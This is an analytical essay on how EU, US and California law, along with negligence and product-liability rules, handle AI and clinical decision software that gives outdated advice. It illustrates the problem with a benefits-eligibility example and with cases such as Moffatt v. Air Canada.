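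*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging versions, inputs and outputs doesn't satisfy the law, because many serious failures come from how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. This is a good practical point, since an ordinary log would show the $2,680 limit but not whether a caseworker compared it with anything. The paper's reading of the law is more doubtful, because Article 12 calls for traceability of the system's functioning, not of the staff's work.

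*Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If the agency kept them only that long, the record of the father's refusal on October 5 could be gone by April 6. Disputes often last longer than six months, as the subpostmasters' cases over Horizon did.

### What overseers and deployers must know

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Those people must also be able to interpret the system's answers, override them and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

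The authority to override is useful, but the duty on awareness of automation bias looks weaker, since warnings about the bias have done little in experiments. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, also find that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Workload is part of that context, and the agency, not the contractor, decides how many cases a caseworker must finish in a day.

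Article 14 doesn't expressly require that the overseer have a source independent of the system. For remote biometric identification, it normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A similar rule for benefits wouldn't have helped the father if both people had checked the same outdated table.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

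Article 13, on instructions for use, may be the most useful provision for dealing with outdated rules. It requires the provider to tell deployers what maintenance the system needs, including software updates, and how often. The contractor could write, "Replace the income table every October 1." Deployers must take measures to follow the instructions, so the yearly replacement would become part of the agency's legal duties. If the contractor left that instruction out, the agency would have to notice on its own that the table needed replacing.

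Two other provisions come close to requiring current content. Article 26 makes deployers responsible for the relevance of any input data they control. The Act's definition of input data could cover a table or web page the assistant consults, and last year's limit is arguably not relevant to this year's application. But the contractor controls the table, and the provision's other requirement, that data be "sufficiently representative", seems to be meant for samples of people.

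Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. That requirement could also apply to outdated rules, but an overall accuracy figure can hide the errors they cause. If 2 percent of applicants have incomes between the old and new limits, an assistant with the old table still decides 98 percent of cases correctly. A provider that had promised 95 percent accuracy would meet its target even though the assistant wrongly refused every family in that range.

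### When an update makes a new system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most systems in Annex III, including those for benefits, the provider does this itself. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a modification is substantial under the Act if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a change of operating system as an example of something that may affect compliance.

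The definition covers only changes to the system. If the government raises an income limit and nobody updates the table, the system hasn't changed, so the rule doesn't apply. It applies only when someone updates the table. If the contractor's first assessment covered replacing the table each year, the contractor can do so without a new assessment. Otherwise, it has to work out whether the new figures affect compliance.

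Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. CERRE describes a company that uses AI to rank job applicants. The company might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, or adjust the weight given to each qualification. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Each change could alter who gets an interview, and how each is classified depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. CERRE wants regulators to publish examples of changes that do and don't count.

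It also describes a chain of hospital systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System C monitors patients for deterioration afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The vendor of A retrains it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so C's alarms may get worse even though C itself hasn't changed.

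No single system has undergone a substantial modification, so it is unclear who has to check the combination. Every company involved in this partial update may have followed the rules. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the real amiodarone alert failed in a similar way.

### Rules for general-purpose models

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus didn't postpone them. *Article 53*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. They must also keep information current for companies that build the model into their own systems, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Those companies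 need to understand the model to meet their own obligations, as *Recital 101* explains.

The information developers give downstream providers must include the model's release date, according to the copy of Annex XII in *EU AI Act*. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for it requires the latest date on which they collected any. That date is a stated knowledge cutoff, which may differ from the model's effective cutoff.

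Article 53 sets no notice period for replacing a model. The information goes to the contractor that builds the assistant, not to the agency that uses it or the father who relies on it. The agency needs a contract term requiring advance notice of a new model if it wants time to repeat its 200 test questions.

California's frontier-model law, which took effect in January 2026, requires more public disclosure. When a developer releases a very large new model or a "substantially modified" version of one, it must publish a short report that includes the release date and intended uses. This makes a major replacement harder to hide. The law probably doesn't cover small adjustments or changes to standing instructions, and the report doesn't have to list which answers have changed.

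### American rules for medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of handling updates. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes planned changes to the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. The agency's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks.

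Suppose a company sells a program that detects irregular heartbeats in recordings. Its plan covers retraining the program on recordings from new brands of equipment. The protocol requires testing each new version on a fixed set of 2,000 recordings, where it must find at least as many irregular heartbeats as the old version and raise no more false alarms. The protocol also explains how the company will tell hospitals about the update. The company can release a new version if it passes, but has to go back to the FDA if it wants the program to detect a different disease.

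The plan permits updates but doesn't require them, so the company could get its plan authorised and then leave the program unchanged for years. The approach also doesn't cover many hospital alerts, because a 2016 law exempts certain decision support from FDA regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its advice for themselves.

A rule that the US health department published in January 2024 covered some of that software. It required developers of certified health-record systems to let users see certain facts about the decision tools they supplied. For alerts based on medical rules, those facts included the source of the advice and the dates of release and revision. For tools that make statistical predictions, they also included how the developer monitored the tool and how often the developer updated it. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a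 wider deregulation of health software.

The proposal would remove useful but limited information. A doctor who knew that a guideline had changed in 2024 could see from the revision date that a rule from 2021 was probably out of date. The date wouldn't have exposed the amiodarone fault, which came from a changed drug code. The regulation also required developers to describe how they updated their systems, but it didn't require them to update on any schedule.

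### Who pays for outdated advice

Courts can order compensation for wrong advice even if no law required an update. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy page required passengers to ask before travelling, and the airline refused his claim.

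Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's site and it saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay Moffatt damages, which PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists as C$812.02.

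By the same reasoning, the benefits agency couldn't defend itself by pointing to the correct limit on its web page. A company that updates one channel and forgets another may be in a weaker position than it expects, because the correct page shows that it knew the right answer.

PYMNTS gives limited evidence for its conclusion that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells people. One of its two main examples is the small-claims decision about Air Canada's chatbot, which binds no other court. The other is a rule invented by the software company Cursor's support bot in 2025, which led to a public correction, not a judgment. It is also unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot repeated an old policy or made one up, though the tribunal didn't need to settle that to decide the case.

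A later American ruling favored the company instead. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court in May 2025 rejected a defamation claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. One of the judge's reasons was that ChatGPT had warned the user that the events came after its knowledge cutoff. The user was a journalist who didn't believe the accusation, so the case doesn't establish that a warning protects a company whose customer acts on outdated advice. According to Mondaq's commentary, a disclaimer is one fact among several, and a weak one if the chatbot is in an official app and answers without any sign of doubt.

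People who get outdated advice from a government may have less protection. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff told him the old rule and gave him an outdated official form. He relied on this advice, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court held that the government's mistake couldn't entitle him to money that Congress hadn't authorised.

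The father's position is different because the law did entitle his family to food aid. But he never applied, and the aid normally starts from the date of application. If he discovered the error in December, he would probably have no simple way to recover the benefits for October and November.

### Who must act when a guideline changes

In medicine, the law places much of the risk on the doctor. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) examines who would be liable in Australia if decision support software gave harmful advice. One problem it considers is software that isn't updated promptly when a clinical guideline changes.

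The main example is a hypothetical design error. A drug database puts medicines into three groups: alpha-blockers, beta-blockers, and drugs that act as both. An engineer wrongly assumes that drugs in the third group are also listed in the first two. The software therefore doesn't recognise that a heart patient is already taking a beta-blocker and recommends another. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose.

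Prictor thinks a court would probably find the doctor negligent. The software only supports decisions, so the doctor still has a duty to exercise judgment, and other doctors are unlikely to testify that relying on it completely is competent practice. A court would also consider how likely such errors are and how hard it would have been to check the patient's medication record. To show that errors are common, Prictor cites the 93 percent figure from the survey of hospital information officers, but that figure is weak evidence of what a doctor should have expected from a particular alert.

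A claim against the developer is harder, because the patient must first show that the developer owed a duty of care. Prictor says developers should find out when guidelines change, update and test the software, encourage users to install the new version, and let them see how current its content is. These practices are sensible, but the legal risk still centres on the doctor. When a guideline changes, it seems the risk should centre on the developer instead, because the developer can correct the software once for every hospital, whereas each doctor would have to notice the change separately.

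The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves some of this risk to developers. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for an injury if its product was defective because it lacked an update needed for safety and supplying that update was within the manufacturer's control. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence.

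This is probably the strongest legal reason for a company to keep medical software current. However, the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so it wouldn't compensate the father for missed benefits. It also excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether an outdated medical rule counts as software or as information, though a rule that a program applies to a patient's record seems closer to software.

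### Records, notice and current content compared

| Regime | Must someone record changes? | Must someone tell users? | Must someone keep content current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Yes, the provider | Deployers get planned changes and maintenance needs | Only indirectly, through accuracy, input data and instructions |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, in the documentation | Companies that build on the model | No |
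| FDA change control plans | Yes | Yes, as the plan sets out | No, the plan only permits updates |
| US health-IT rule as published in 2024 | Revision dates | Yes, on the user's screen | No |
| California's frontier-model law | Yes, for major versions | Yes, in a public report | No |
| Negligence and product liability | No | Not as a general rule | Indirectly, after someone suffers harm |

The laws are weakest on the last question. One likely reason is that most of them regulate products, and a regulator can tell that a product has changed by comparing two versions of it. To tell that its content is out of date, the regulator has to compare it with benefit rules, drug codes or medical guidelines, which differ by field. Aviation shows that the problem can be solved, at least where a single authority sets the dates on which facts change.

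A company can therefore document every version of a system, describe its maintenance and tell customers about each release without ever removing an outdated rule.

### The objection about burden

Companies object that these duties cost too much for software that changes constantly. The EU partly accepted this when it postponed the high-risk rules and acknowledged that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". CERRE, whose project had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, warns that reading the rules too broadly could impose significant costs on ordinary testing and use.

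For stale knowledge, the best version of this objection is that higher costs make updates less frequent, so systems rely on older information. In the earlier example of a pinned model, each switch cost $20,000 and the best interval between switches was about five months. If a new legal assessment meant to make updates safer raised the cost to $80,000, the best interval would double to nearly ten months, and users would get older answers.

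The Act already limits the work providers must do to comply. A provider can describe expected changes in its first assessment and make them later without repeating the assessment. CERRE points out that even after a substantial modification, EU product guidance doesn't require new tests of aspects the change didn't affect. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for their documentation.

Prictor quotes a warning that hospitals would find it "a daunting task" to follow every outside change and retest their software before each upgrade. This is a good argument against requiring a full assessment after every small correction, but a much weaker one against asking the contractor to record when it last replaced an income table and when that table expires.
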